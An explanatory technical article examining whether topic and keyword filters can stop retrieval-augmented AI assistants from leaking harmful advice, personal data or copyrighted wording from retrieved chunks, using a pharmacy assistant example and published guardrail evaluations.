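# Whether topic filters can stop retrieved text from leaking unwanted content in retrieval-augmented systems

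## How retrieved text reaches the user, and what counts as a leak

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to a large language model, which uses both the question and the passages to write its answer. Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to connect a model with knowledge it did not acquire in training, such as a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news.

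Any text in the document store can end up in an answer, including text the operator never meant to publish. Many operators therefore add guardrails, which are components outside the main model that inspect text and allow, change or block it. A topic filter is a guardrail that decides by checking a text's subject against a list of permitted or denied subjects. How much protection it gives depends on where in the system it works and on what makes a passage unwanted.

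Suppose a pharmacy puts a RAG assistant on its website. Its topic filter allows "medicines" and blocks "politics" and "illegal drugs". A customer asks whether a certain painkiller is safe to take with his blood pressure tablets.

### From document to answer

Long before the customer types anything, software converts each document to plain text and cuts it into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as single units. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and lets neighbouring chunks overlap. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Vector Stores* lists a default chunk size of up to 800 tokens, with an overlap of 400. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, uses chunks of about 300 tokens by default.

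Chunk size and overlap affect how well a filter can keep text from leaking. With an overlap of half a chunk, nearly every sentence of a long document appears in two chunks, so blocking one still leaves the sentence in the other. A fixed window also splits text mid-thought, as Tang and colleagues point out. A long support ticket could end up with the customer's name in one chunk and her illness in another. A chunk from a forum thread could contain advice without the reply that warns against it.

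Next, a separate model computes an embedding for each chunk. An embedding is a list of numbers that places a text as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The lists are long: the experiments in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) relied on a small embedding model that turns every chunk into 384 numbers. A common way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

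$$\cos(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the question, $c$ that of a chunk, $q\cdot c$ the sum of the products of their matching entries, and $\lVert q\rVert$ and $\lVert c\rVert$ their lengths. Suppose each embedding has just two entries. A question at (0.8, 0.6) and a chunk at (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, which is very close. A chunk at (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so by this measure it is unrelated to the question.

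When the question arrives, the same model embeds it, and the system fetches the $k$ highest-scoring chunks. The number is usually small; *A Systems-Level Analysis* tried values from 2 to 5. Commercial products add refinements. OpenAI's file-search tool rewrites the user's question, splits a complicated one into several searches, runs a keyword search alongside the embedding search, and reranks the results. The keyword search helps with exact strings such as product codes. An operator can also set a minimum score, though OpenAI's *Retrieval* warns that a high minimum may exclude useful chunks.

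Retrieval is designed to find relevant passages, and the cosine formula does not account for whether a passage is true, who wrote it or who may read it. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) notes that chunks close together in the space tend to be retrieved together. A question about painkillers will therefore tend to bring up whatever the store holds about them.

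For the pharmacy's customer the search returns four chunks:

- a passage from the painkiller's official leaflet;
- a forum post whose author gives unsafe advice about taking the two medicines together;
- a support ticket that names another customer and describes her illness;
- a page that an employee once pasted in from a copyrighted handbook.

Such a mixture is plausible. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard knowledge base as a collection from public and private sources, with examples ranging from Wikipedia and Reddit to a hospital's patient records.

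The system now builds the prompt, which is the text the model reads. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a simple template with an instruction to answer from the context, then five chunks, then the question. The model writes its answer from this text and from what it learned in training. It may quote the leaflet word for word, add the forum post's advice to the same sentence, or leave either out.

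Chunks can also reach the user directly, without the model rewriting them. Many RAG products cite their sources, and the AWS service for querying document stores returns the full content of the cited chunks alongside the answer. AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data* states that its guardrails apply to the user's input and the generated response, but not to the retrieved references. So if the pharmacy's website shows a "view source" panel, a customer could open it and read the original support ticket, unless the developers have added their own check.

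In the process described so far, the steps run once, in a fixed order. In newer, agentic systems, the model determines whether to search, what to search for and how often. Tang and colleagues observe that the stages stay the same. However, the model may receive chunks several times during a single answer.

### Where a guardrail can act

There are three points on this route at which a guardrail can inspect text, and the text differs at each.

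An input check runs on the user's question before the system retrieves any text. In the pharmacy example, it covers only the customer's one-sentence question about a painkiller and blood pressure tablets, not the four chunks retrieved afterward. It can block a question about an election, but it can't detect unwanted content in the chunks retrieved for a question about medicine.

A retrieval check is applied to the chunks after the search and before the model receives them. This is the only stage where the retrieved text is available in its original wording, with each chunk still separate and, if the operator kept such records, linked to its source and date. The drawback is that the check has to screen passages the model might never have used.

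An output check examines the generated answer before the user sees it. By then, the model may have merged the leaflet and the forum post into one paragraph. Unless the operator also supplies the retrieved chunks for comparison, the check has only the answer, with no record of which source each clause came from.

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, documentation for its guardrail library, describes all three as "rails", along with two more that govern conversation flow and tool use. NVIDIA lists topic control among the uses of input rails. For retrieval rails it lists document filtering and chunk validation, and for output rails response filtering, fact checking and the removal of sensitive data. Input and output rails are the most common, according to NVIDIA. The reference design in AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications Using Amazon Bedrock* follows this pattern, with one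 guardrail evaluation on the prompt and another on the response.

In *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) treat leakage through retrieved chunks and leakage through the answer as separate risks. They found that proposals for protecting the answer deal mostly with risks from the language model itself, and much less with data retrieved from the store.

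### What makes a disclosure a leak

A RAG system is meant to pass on what its documents contain, so repeating retrieved text is not in itself a leak. The customer should get the leaflet's warning, preferably in close to its original wording. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026), a security paper, also describes some disclosure of the store's content as necessary to the task.

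Arzanipour and colleagues offer a formal definition to start from. Let $S$ be the sensitive part of the knowledge base and $y$ the answer. Verbatim leakage occurs if some $s$ in $S$ appears inside $y$:

$$\exists s \in S \ \text{ such that } \ s \subseteq y$$

This condition is clear and easy to test, but too narrow in two ways. It covers only exact copies, so an answer that reports the other customer's illness in different words would not count as a leak. When measuring an attack, Arzanipour and colleagues loosen the condition and ask whether the similarity between answer and document exceeds a threshold. The original condition also treats sensitivity as a fixed property of the text, the same for every reader. The woman named in the support ticket may surely see it, and so may the employee who handles it.

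*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the reader through a disclosure policy. It defines protected knowledge as content that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what the policy permits. Helen Nissenbaum's older theory of contextual integrity, from the philosophy of privacy, similarly holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which somebody shared it. Drawing on her theory, *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a user's applications, judges whether a flow to a particular recipient is appropriate, regardless of how sensitive the item is on its own.

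A leak occurs when a user receives retrieved material that they should not receive under the operator's policy. Deciding whether something is a leak therefore requires knowing the text, the user and the policy. The definition covers material shown in the "view source" panel as well as in the answer. A chunk that the system retrieved but the model ignored is a near miss rather than a leak.

A verbatim leak repeats a source's wording, while a fact leak conveys its protected information in any wording. In a test system, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Protection Is Not One Event* that a guard against copied word sequences eliminated copying of 20-token runs, but an attacker with three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

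### Three kinds of unwanted material

Which form matters depends on why the operator wants the material kept back, and the pharmacy's chunks illustrate three different reasons.

The forum post is harmful content. It is public, so repeating it reveals no secret, but a customer might act on it. A polite paraphrase is as dangerous as the original, perhaps more so once it carries the pharmacy's name. Research on RAG usually classes such material separately from leaks. Xu and colleagues use "confidentiality" for the extraction of protected knowledge and put wrong or manipulated answers under "integrity", mostly in connection with attackers who plant documents. But a system can retrieve a harmful post that no attacker planted, and the definition above includes it because, for the operator, it is still a retrieved passage that should not have reached the customer.

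The support ticket is personal data. Bodea and colleagues distinguish private information, such as a person's medical history, from confidential information, which parties share under an agreement to keep it secret, such as a company's internal project papers. They then treat the two together, and for most purposes a RAG operator can too. In both cases, whether a disclosure is a leak depends on who receives it, and rewording the text does not prevent a leak if the facts still identify the person or the project.

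The wording of the handbook page is protected. The pharmacy may be happy for a customer to learn what the page says about the two medicines, but it does not want the assistant to reproduce the publisher's sentences. Only a verbatim copy or a very close paraphrase counts as a leak here, so putting the information in substantially different words largely removes the problem.

### Leaks without an attacker

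Retrieved text can leak to users who are not attacking the system, like the pharmacy's customer, though much of the literature studies people who set out to extract documents. Arzanipour and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case, in which someone asks a medical assistant about the common side effects of radiation therapy and the answer includes identifiable details of a patient. AWS warns its customers that sensitive data left in the store may leak inadvertently to unauthorised users. Such data is often put there unintentionally as well. Bodea and colleagues describe people who put personal details into a document without realising that a RAG system will later index it.

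Measurements of accidental leaks are harder to find. The closest here is *PrivacyBench* by Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025), who generated the messages, emails, purchases and blog posts of 48 fictional people, hid secrets in them, and recorded who was allowed to know each secret. Five assistants, each using a different 2025 model, then answered questions on behalf of these people. Another model asked the questions, for up to ten rounds.

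Mukhopadhyay and colleagues stress that a secret leaks in such a system only if the search retrieves it and the model then uses it. With no special privacy instruction, the search retrieved a secret document in 62.80% of turns with someone who should not have had it, and the assistants revealed the secret in 15.80% of conversations. The first figure counts turns and the second counts conversations, so one should not be subtracted from the other. Direct questions about the secret led to leaks in 16.31% of conversations, and indirect discussion of related subjects led to leaks in 15.28%.

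Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude from that last pair of numbers that exposure is often incidental. The design doesn't fully support this, because the questioning model steered towards the secret even in the roundabout conversations, and the people and their documents were synthetic. The 15.28% is therefore not an estimate of how often an ordinary customer would come across private information by accident. The experiment does support the claim that a conversation that only comes near a subject can bring up private documents about it, and that the model does not reliably withhold them.

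In the pharmacy example, the question, all four chunks and any sensible answer are about medicines. The operator wants text from the leaflet to reach the user, but not the forum post, the ticket or the handbook's sentences. Can a topic filter separate them at any of the three checkpoints, and if not, what kind of check can?

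## How topic and keyword filters decide

Filters take a piece of text and return a decision to allow or block it, often with a score. Operators can choose from four main designs. A keyword filter checks whether the text contains listed words or patterns. The other three are topic filters, which use similarity to example texts, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a language model that reads a written list of topics.

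A filter can miss unwanted text and let it pass, or raise a false alarm and block acceptable text. Researchers usually report recall, the share of unwanted texts that the filter blocks, and precision, the share of blocked texts that are unwanted. A recall of 0.75 means that the filter missed a quarter of the unwanted texts.

### Words and patterns

A keyword filter searches the raw text for every entry on a list and, if it finds one, blocks the text or masks the matching part. In a typical version, described in AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, an operator can enter up to 10,000 items of up to three words each, and the filter looks for exact matches in prompts and responses. Operators can also turn on a list of profanities that AWS keeps up to date. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* places regular expressions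 under the filter for sensitive information. Operators can use these to describe a pattern, such as two letters followed by six digits.

The rules are easy to read, and when the filter blocks something, the match shows why. They work well for anything with a fixed spelling or format, such as a project's code name or a customer number. If every support ticket at the pharmacy has a ticket number in the same format, one pattern will catch any chunk that includes the number, but it will miss the next chunk of the same ticket if that chunk mentions the illness without the number.

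Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi point out in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* (2026) that keyword filters miss synonyms, spelling variants and paraphrases. They also say that these filters raise few false alarms, which can only be true for words that rarely occur in acceptable text. They measured neither claim. Suppose the pharmacy puts "overdose" on its list. The painkiller's leaflet uses the word to warn people how much is too much, so the filter raises a false alarm and blocks the warning. The filter misses the forum post about the same painkiller, whose author has taken both medicines for years and feels fine, because the post contains no listed word.

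The operator can count false alarms of this sort in advance by searching the document store for each listed word and reading the matches. The count will differ between stores. For example, blocking "overdose" might cause few false alarms for a travel agent but many for a pharmacy.

### Similarity to example texts

The second design compares embeddings. The operator collects some texts on a topic, and an embedding model turns each into a vector $e_i$. The simplest version averages these into one point, the centroid:

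$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

When a new text arrives, the filter embeds it and computes its cosine similarity with $C$. If the examples represent a permitted topic, the filter blocks texts that score below a threshold, and if they represent a denied topic, it blocks texts that score above one. Another version keeps the examples separate and gives the new text the label of its nearest neighbours. Both versions output a decision and a similarity score.

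Such a filter needs only a handful of examples and no training beyond choosing a threshold. It can recognise a question about whom to vote for as political even if the word "election" never appears. But when the filter checks for a permitted topic, a high threshold rejects legitimate questions and a low one lets irrelevant ones through.

Long texts cause a further problem, because one vector has to stand for everything in them. A simplified calculation shows how a single unwanted sentence can disappear. Treat a text's embedding as the plain average of its $n$ sentence vectors. One sentence is on the denied topic and has the vector $d$. The others all have the same vector $p$, which is at right angles to $d$, and both vectors have length 1. The text's embedding is then

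$$v=\frac{d+(n-1)\,p}{n}$$

Its product with $d$ is $1/n$, since $p$ contributes nothing, and its length is $\sqrt{(n-1)^2+1}\,/\,n$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\cos(v,d)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(n-1)^2+1}}$$

The similarity is 0.71 for a text of two sentences, 0.45 for three and 0.11 for ten. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 therefore misses the denied sentence in any text of three sentences or more. AWS's default chunk of about 300 tokens holds perhaps a dozen sentences, which would put the similarity near 0.09.

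Comparing the text with the permitted topic doesn't help. Its cosine with $p$ is $(n-1)/\sqrt{(n-1)^2+1}$, which is 0.89 for three sentences and 0.99 for ten, so longer texts look more acceptable. Lowering the threshold on the denied topic to 0.1 would catch the ten-sentence text. But the vectors of unrelated real passages are rarely at exact right angles, so a threshold that low would probably block much of the store.

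Real encoders process the words of a passage together before producing its vector, rather than taking a plain average, so one striking sentence may count for more or less than its share. The calculation shows a tendency, not the exact values to expect from any particular product.

The remedy is to check each sentence separately and block the chunk if any sentence scores above the threshold. In the simplified model, the denied sentence then scores 1 however long the text is. But a sentence such as "Two at once is fine" has no clear topic on its own, and more checks mean more chances for false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of acceptable sentences, independently of one another, it will flag $1-0.99^{12}$, or about 11%, of acceptable twelve-sentence chunks.

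### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples of on-topic and off-topic text how to separate the two. A support vector machine (SVM), one of the older methods, finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups of embeddings. It then labels a new text by which side of the boundary its embedding falls on.

Newer classifiers can take the operator's description of the assistant as a second input, so one classifier can serve many applications. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) built two of these in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*. They thought most developers had no user data to train on before launch, so they had GPT-4o write over two million pairs, each with a system prompt (the developer's instructions to an assistant) and a user prompt that did or did not fit those instructions. Their bi-encoder embeds the two prompts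 separately, then combines the vectors, while their cross-encoder reads both prompts as one sequence. Both return a probability that the user's prompt is off-topic, and the operator sets the threshold at which the system refuses.

Chua and colleagues tested several designs on 17,201 held-out pairs. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two, assuming that on-topic and off-topic pairs were equally common, as they were in the full collection.

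| Method | Recall | Precision | Implied share of on-topic prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with a threshold | 0.42 | 0.97 | 1% |
| Nearest neighbours, six examples | 0.63 | 0.94 | 4% |
| Cross-encoder without task training | 0.93 | 0.53 | 82% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini asked to label the prompt | 0.99 | 0.95 | 5% |

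The untrained cross-encoder caught nearly every off-topic prompt because it blocked nearly every prompt, so recall alone is a poor guide. The cosine filter rarely blocked legitimate prompts but missed 58% of off-topic ones, partly because of where Chua and colleagues set the threshold. Given one off-topic and one on-topic prompt at random, the cosine score ranked them correctly 89% of the time, so a different threshold would have caught more off-topic prompts but raised more false alarms.

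The scores near 0.99 may be inflated because GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs, and a classifier can learn a writer's habits along with the intended distinction. Chua and colleagues found consistent results on pairs written by three other models, which reduces this concern. But those pairs were also synthetic, and the researchers acknowledge that real usage might differ significantly.

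Vendors often let operators adjust such a classifier through two settings, a list of topics and a threshold. TrueFoundry's *Topic Filtering*, documentation for a gateway that passes requests to language models, gives an example that denies "medical advice" and "profanity" with a threshold of 0.8 for questions and 0.9 for answers. Text must be more closely related to a topic to trigger the filter at a higher threshold, so an operator who copies the example will check answers less strictly than questions.

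### A comparison on export control

Rzepka and colleagues compared a centroid filter with an SVM in a real application, a Japanese assistant that answers questions about export control, the rules on which goods and technologies may leave the country. The operator wanted to reject unrelated questions before paying for a language model to answer them.

Rzepka and colleagues had very little data, which is probably common for a narrow subject. An expert who handles such enquiries had written 86 questions. For the SVM, they added 86 unrelated or dangerous questions from a Japanese safety test. They computed the centroid from the expert's questions alone and set its threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy on all 172 questions. They then added one to five export-control terms to each of a set of other questions that the assistant should refuse, and tested whether these terms would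 get unrelated questions past either filter.

The table shows the share of questions refused in the larger of the two test sets, which had 336 questions, for five embedding models.

| Embedding model | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |
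| bge-m3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| bert-base-japanese | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid filter is more robust than the SVM. They argue that the expert's questions form a tight cluster, so any added material, even relevant vocabulary, moves a question away from the centre. Only the first row fits this explanation well. With the other four models, the centroid refused fewer questions than the SVM at every number of added terms in this test set, and with one of them it refused almost none at the highest number. The dilution calculation predicts such a decline, since words from the permitted subject pull the average towards it. The choice of embedding model seems to have mattered more than the choice between centroid and SVM. The model in the first row also took about ten times as long to run as the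 smallest one.

The test also lacks new export-control questions that the filters should have let through, so a filter that refused every question would have scored 100% throughout. The centroid filter in the first row is unlikely to refuse everything, because its threshold was tuned on legitimate questions, but its false-alarm rate is unknown.

### Language models with a written list

In the fourth design, a language model reads the text and a list of permitted or denied topics, then labels whether the text belongs to any of them. The operator needs a good description of the topics but doesn't have to collect example texts or train a model. In the test by Chua and colleagues, GPT-4o mini did this well but raised more false alarms than their trained classifiers.

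Amazon's cloud service lets operators define topics the same way, although it does not disclose what kind of model applies the definitions. According to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, an operator can add up to 30 denied topics, each with a name, a definition and up to five optional sample phrases. A definition can be up to 200 characters long, or up to 1,000 in the Standard tier described in AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*. The operator can turn each topic on or off separately for prompts and responses, and choose whether a match is blocked or only reported.

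AWS also advises operators not to write a definition as an instruction or in negative terms, such as "all contents except medical information". The pharmacy therefore has to list the subjects it wants to exclude, even though it would be more natural to say that its assistant may discuss only medicines. A subject that nobody thought to list will pass the filter.

A topic filter's decisions can change even when its written definition stays the same. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that the company periodically updates the models behind its safeguards and applies the updates automatically. AWS therefore recommends that customers keep testing.

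Some operators use no separate filter and instead instruct the main model to stay on topic. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024), an NVIDIA study, tested how well models of the time followed such instructions. The researchers generated 1,080 conversations in nine fields, including health, banking and travel, and wrote "distractors" for each, which are user turns that lead away from the assistant's task. They also trained models on these conversations, except the banking ones, which they kept for testing. A model passed if its reply to a distractor contained a refusal, which a program detected by looking for stock phrases.

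GPT-4 Turbo refused 74% of the distractors that another copy of the model had written. Sreedhar and colleagues then asked two specialists in dialogue systems to write distractors for 20 banking conversations, and GPT-4 Turbo refused 52.5% of those. A 43-billion-parameter model trained on the GPT-4 conversations refused 99% of the model-written distractors but 75% of the human-written ones. When trained instead on another generator's conversations, it refused 95% of the human-written distractors, but it also refused 3.3% of legitimate turns, compared with 0.5% for the first version.

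The human distractors were harder because they stayed closer to the subject. To check this, Sreedhar and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each distractor and the turn before it, and found it was higher for the human ones. In their example, after an assistant has booked a flight to Miami, a request for a good book is plainly off-topic, but a question about the best beaches near Miami sounds like part of the same conversation. The drop appeared in every model they tested on both sets, trained or not, though all the models in the study are now old and current ones may well score higher.

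When Sreedhar and colleagues sorted the rules in their instructions by type, only 2.2% named a disallowed subject, fewer than the study's title might suggest. Most of the others dealt with the flow of the conversation, its tone, or the subjects the assistant may discuss. The 2.2% figure is doubtful because the published shares add up to 104.6%, and the accompanying text mentions about one prohibition per prompt, which would be 8 to 10% of the rules. With either figure, the conversations mainly taught models to keep to a task and only occasionally to recognise a banned topic.

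### Questions, chunks or answers

Any of the four designs could check a question, a chunk or an answer, but topic filters, like other guardrails, usually check only the question and the answer. TrueFoundry's example has settings for input and output but none for retrieved text.

Retrieved chunks reach the model as part of its input, so whether a filter reads them depends on how the developer marks up the prompt. According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, a guardrail processes the complete prompt if it contains no tags, and otherwise only the tagged parts. Checking less text is faster and cheaper, and AWS suggests that developers of RAG applications may need to check only the user's question, since the search results come from "trusted sources".

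That suggestion is reasonable for a store that holds only approved leaflets. For the pharmacy, it would exempt the forum post, the support ticket and the handbook page from inspection. Documents often enter a store because they are useful, which doesn't mean anyone has cleared each sentence for the public.

Operators can check retrieved chunks with a guardrail. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* describes how to call the guardrail without a language model. Its example checks a question before the search begins, but a developer could also send each chunk through the guardrail after the search. agentgateway's *Bedrock Guardrails*, documentation for another gateway, describes a request filter that checks the results of tool calls by default. In an agentic system, where the model calls a search tool, those results include the retrieved text.

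None of the published tests scored passages from documents or text leaked from them. Chua and colleagues scored user prompts against system prompts, Rzepka and colleagues scored questions, and Sreedhar and colleagues scored a chatbot's replies to single turns of a conversation. Questions tend to be short and about one thing, while a chunk of 300 or 800 tokens is longer and often covers several, so these recall figures can't be assumed to hold for a retrieval check.

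### A text's subject and its content

Topic filters give real protection when the operator wants to keep out a whole subject. If the pharmacy's store contains a folder of election leaflets by mistake, a filter that denies politics can remove those chunks whatever they say. The same applies to a bank that wants its assistant to avoid cryptocurrencies, one of AWS's examples. The operator can explain the rule to a lawyer in one sentence, and enforcing it adds little delay. On an older data-centre chip, the bi-encoder built by Chua and colleagues took 0.027 seconds per pair, so checking four chunks one after another would add about a tenth of a second. Blocking a question at the input also saves money, because AWS doesn't charge for the model call if the model isn't run.

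A topic filter can also catch harmful requests that fall outside the assistant's subject. Chua and colleagues paired harmful prompts from three collections with randomly chosen system prompts, and their bi-encoder flagged 99%, 97% and 86% of them as off-topic. The random pairing probably inflated these rates. A request for help making a dangerous drug is unrelated to a tax assistant's job but much closer to a pharmacy assistant's.

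Checking sentence by sentence prevents dilution, and better training can reduce misses on subtle changes of subject. Neither helps when the unwanted text is on a permitted subject. Write $T(x)$ for the subject of a text $x$. A topic filter's decision $D$ depends on the text only through its subject:

$$D(x)=g\big(T(x)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the operator's list, which assigns "allow" or "block" to each subject. If two texts have the same subject, then $T$ has the same value for both, and so does $D$. The pharmacy's leaflet and the forum post are both about taking a painkiller with blood pressure tablets, so even a filter that identifies subjects perfectly will pass both or block both.

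Defining topics more finely would not let the pharmacy's topic filter separate safe advice from unsafe advice. A rule against "advice on combining medicines" would also block the leaflet and any useful answer to the customer, since both give such advice. A rule against "unsafe advice on combining medicines" would separate the two if a filter could apply it, but "unsafe" is not a subject. The filter would have to work out what the passage recommends and whether that would hurt somebody. This would make it a content-level check (a guardrail that decides by what a text says or contains), even if the operator had entered the rule as a topic.

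The line between filtering by what a text is about and filtering by what it does is blurred in practice. AWS's sample definition of "investment advice" covers enquiries, guidance and recommendations, so it partly describes what a text does. A language model with a written list can take such wording into account better than a centroid can. One way to tell whether a rule depends on more than subject is to check whether two passages on the same subject could receive different decisions under it.

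The support ticket is also about medicines, but the problem is the personal data in it. AWS advises operators not to use denied topics to catch names or other entities, and to use its word and personal-data filters instead. The pharmacy could deny the topic "customers' illnesses", but it would then turn away people who ask about their own. None of the four designs, as described here, takes the reader's identity as an input.

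The pharmacy objects only to the wording of the handbook page. A pharmacist's summary would have the same subject as the original, so a topic filter could not tell them apart. A keyword list could include short phrases from the publisher's text, but phrases of at most three words are too short to distinguish copying from coincidence. To detect the copied sentences, a filter would need the handbook itself for comparison.

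## How content-level checks decide

Content-level checks use different methods to find harmful advice, personal data and copied wording. Each method needs something different from the operator, such as a written policy, copies of the protected texts or the retrieved chunks.

### A fixed list of hazards

A harm classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a set list of categories. Meta's Llama Guard models are probably the best known. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the prompt contains the category list, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message from the user or from the assistant. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the message is unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second. Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories, including specialised advice, privacy and intellectual property.

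Operators can also get a score and set a threshold on it. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the score is the probability of the first token, which serves as the probability that the text is unsafe. A passage that scores 0.4 gets through at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3.

Many categories have names that look like subjects but definitions that describe what a text does. NVIDIA's *Content Moderation and Safety Checks with NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails* includes a sample policy for an early Llama Guard model. Under violence and hate, the policy lists what the assistant should not do, such as encouraging violence, and what it can do, such as discussing violent events in history. Two texts on the same subject can therefore receive different labels.

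The general definitions fit a pharmacy badly, though. *LLaMA Guard 4*, from the Qatari computing institute QCRI, reproduces Meta's definitions for Llama Guard 4. In these, "specialized advice" covers medical advice as well as text that presents dangerous activities as safe. Both the forum post and the leaflet fit this definition, so the classifier may block the leaflet if the pharmacy leaves the category on, and will let the forum post through if the pharmacy turns it off. The privacy category covers nonpublic information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security, which may or may not include a customer's illness. The classifier has no copy of the handbook, so it would have to recognise the page from its training.

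Harm classifiers also miss a lot of text that does fall under their categories. On pooled benchmarks in *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma, a similar classifier from Google, missed 50.2%. Some of the items come from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minorities, so these rates may not apply to medical advice.

Harmful text seems especially hard to detect when it contains no alarming words. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with over five million queries. The services missed 33% to 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, where the hostility is mostly implicit, and 2% to 28% of those in a collection of more explicit comments. The service that missed 2% also flagged 58% of the acceptable comments. The tests date from 2024 and vendors update these services, but the pattern is relevant to the forum post,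 which has a friendly tone and no suspicious vocabulary.

### Policies written by the operator

Some newer models apply the developer's policy instead of a fixed list. OpenAI released two of them, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the developer supplies the policy with each text, and the model reasons step by step before it gives a label. The developer can read this reasoning and can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

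The pharmacy could write, "Block text that tells readers they can combine medicines without asking a pharmacist or doctor. Allow warnings and official dosage instructions." This rule would block the forum post and allow the leaflet if the model applies it correctly. A second rule could block text that links a named person to an illness.

The larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with several policies at once, and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. TechInformed, citing OpenAI's technical report, says that classifiers trained on large labelled collections can still do better on some complex risks, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power, which may make it impractical to check every message.

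In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested such models in more detail. They used language models to write 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and had about 29 rules in total. The hardest policies had about 33 rules, written in an invented vocabulary so that models could not rely on familiar ideas of safety. A model passed only if it named exactly the rules that the conversation broke.

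The table shows how often two of the models managed this. In the rows marked "one rule at a time", the researchers asked about each rule separately and supplied the parts of the policy relevant to it.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
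| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

A single mistake on any rule counts as a failure, so these scores understate how well the models judge individual rules. If mistakes on different rules were independent, a model that judged each rule correctly 96.2% of the time would get 16 rules right in about 54% of cases and 29 rules right in about a third. GPT-5.5 scored close to both figures, so its drop between the first two columns may come mostly from the larger number of rules. The same calculation predicts about 18% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b in the second column, but the model scored only 2.0%. The exceptions and conditions seem to have caused the extra failures, and asking about one rule at a time solved most of the problem. A pharmacy with three or four plain rules has an easier task than any in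 this test, and could run a separate check for each rule.

False alarms are another risk. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a set of random posts. The model gemma3 flagged 28.1% of them when given one type of example and 55.1% when given another. Gemini 3.5 flagged fewer than 6% in all three of the study's settings.

### The same model can judge subject or content

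A policy-reading model would work as a topic filter if an operator gave it the rule "allow only text about medicines". With the rule about combining medicines, the same model would work as a content-level check. The kind of check depends on the rule the operator sets, so a product's name or design doesn't determine it.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a guardrail that combines both kinds of judgment. It selects the policies that apply to a text, then labels the text under those policies. On 7,033 test cases, it chose the right policy 93.10% of the time and reached 93.72% accuracy on safety, taking 240 milliseconds on average for the whole process. Selecting policies first could bring back the weakness of topic filters. If the guardrail treated the support ticket as a text about medicines and selected only the medical policy, it would never apply the privacy rule.

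Models also don't always apply the rule they are given. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had four models judge the same texts under three separate rules, which covered offensive wording, the author's harmful intention, and usable instructions for causing harm. A question about how to get away with murder, for example, has a harmful intention but contains no instructions, so it breaks the second rule but not the third. Llama 3.1 70B labelled it unsafe under both.

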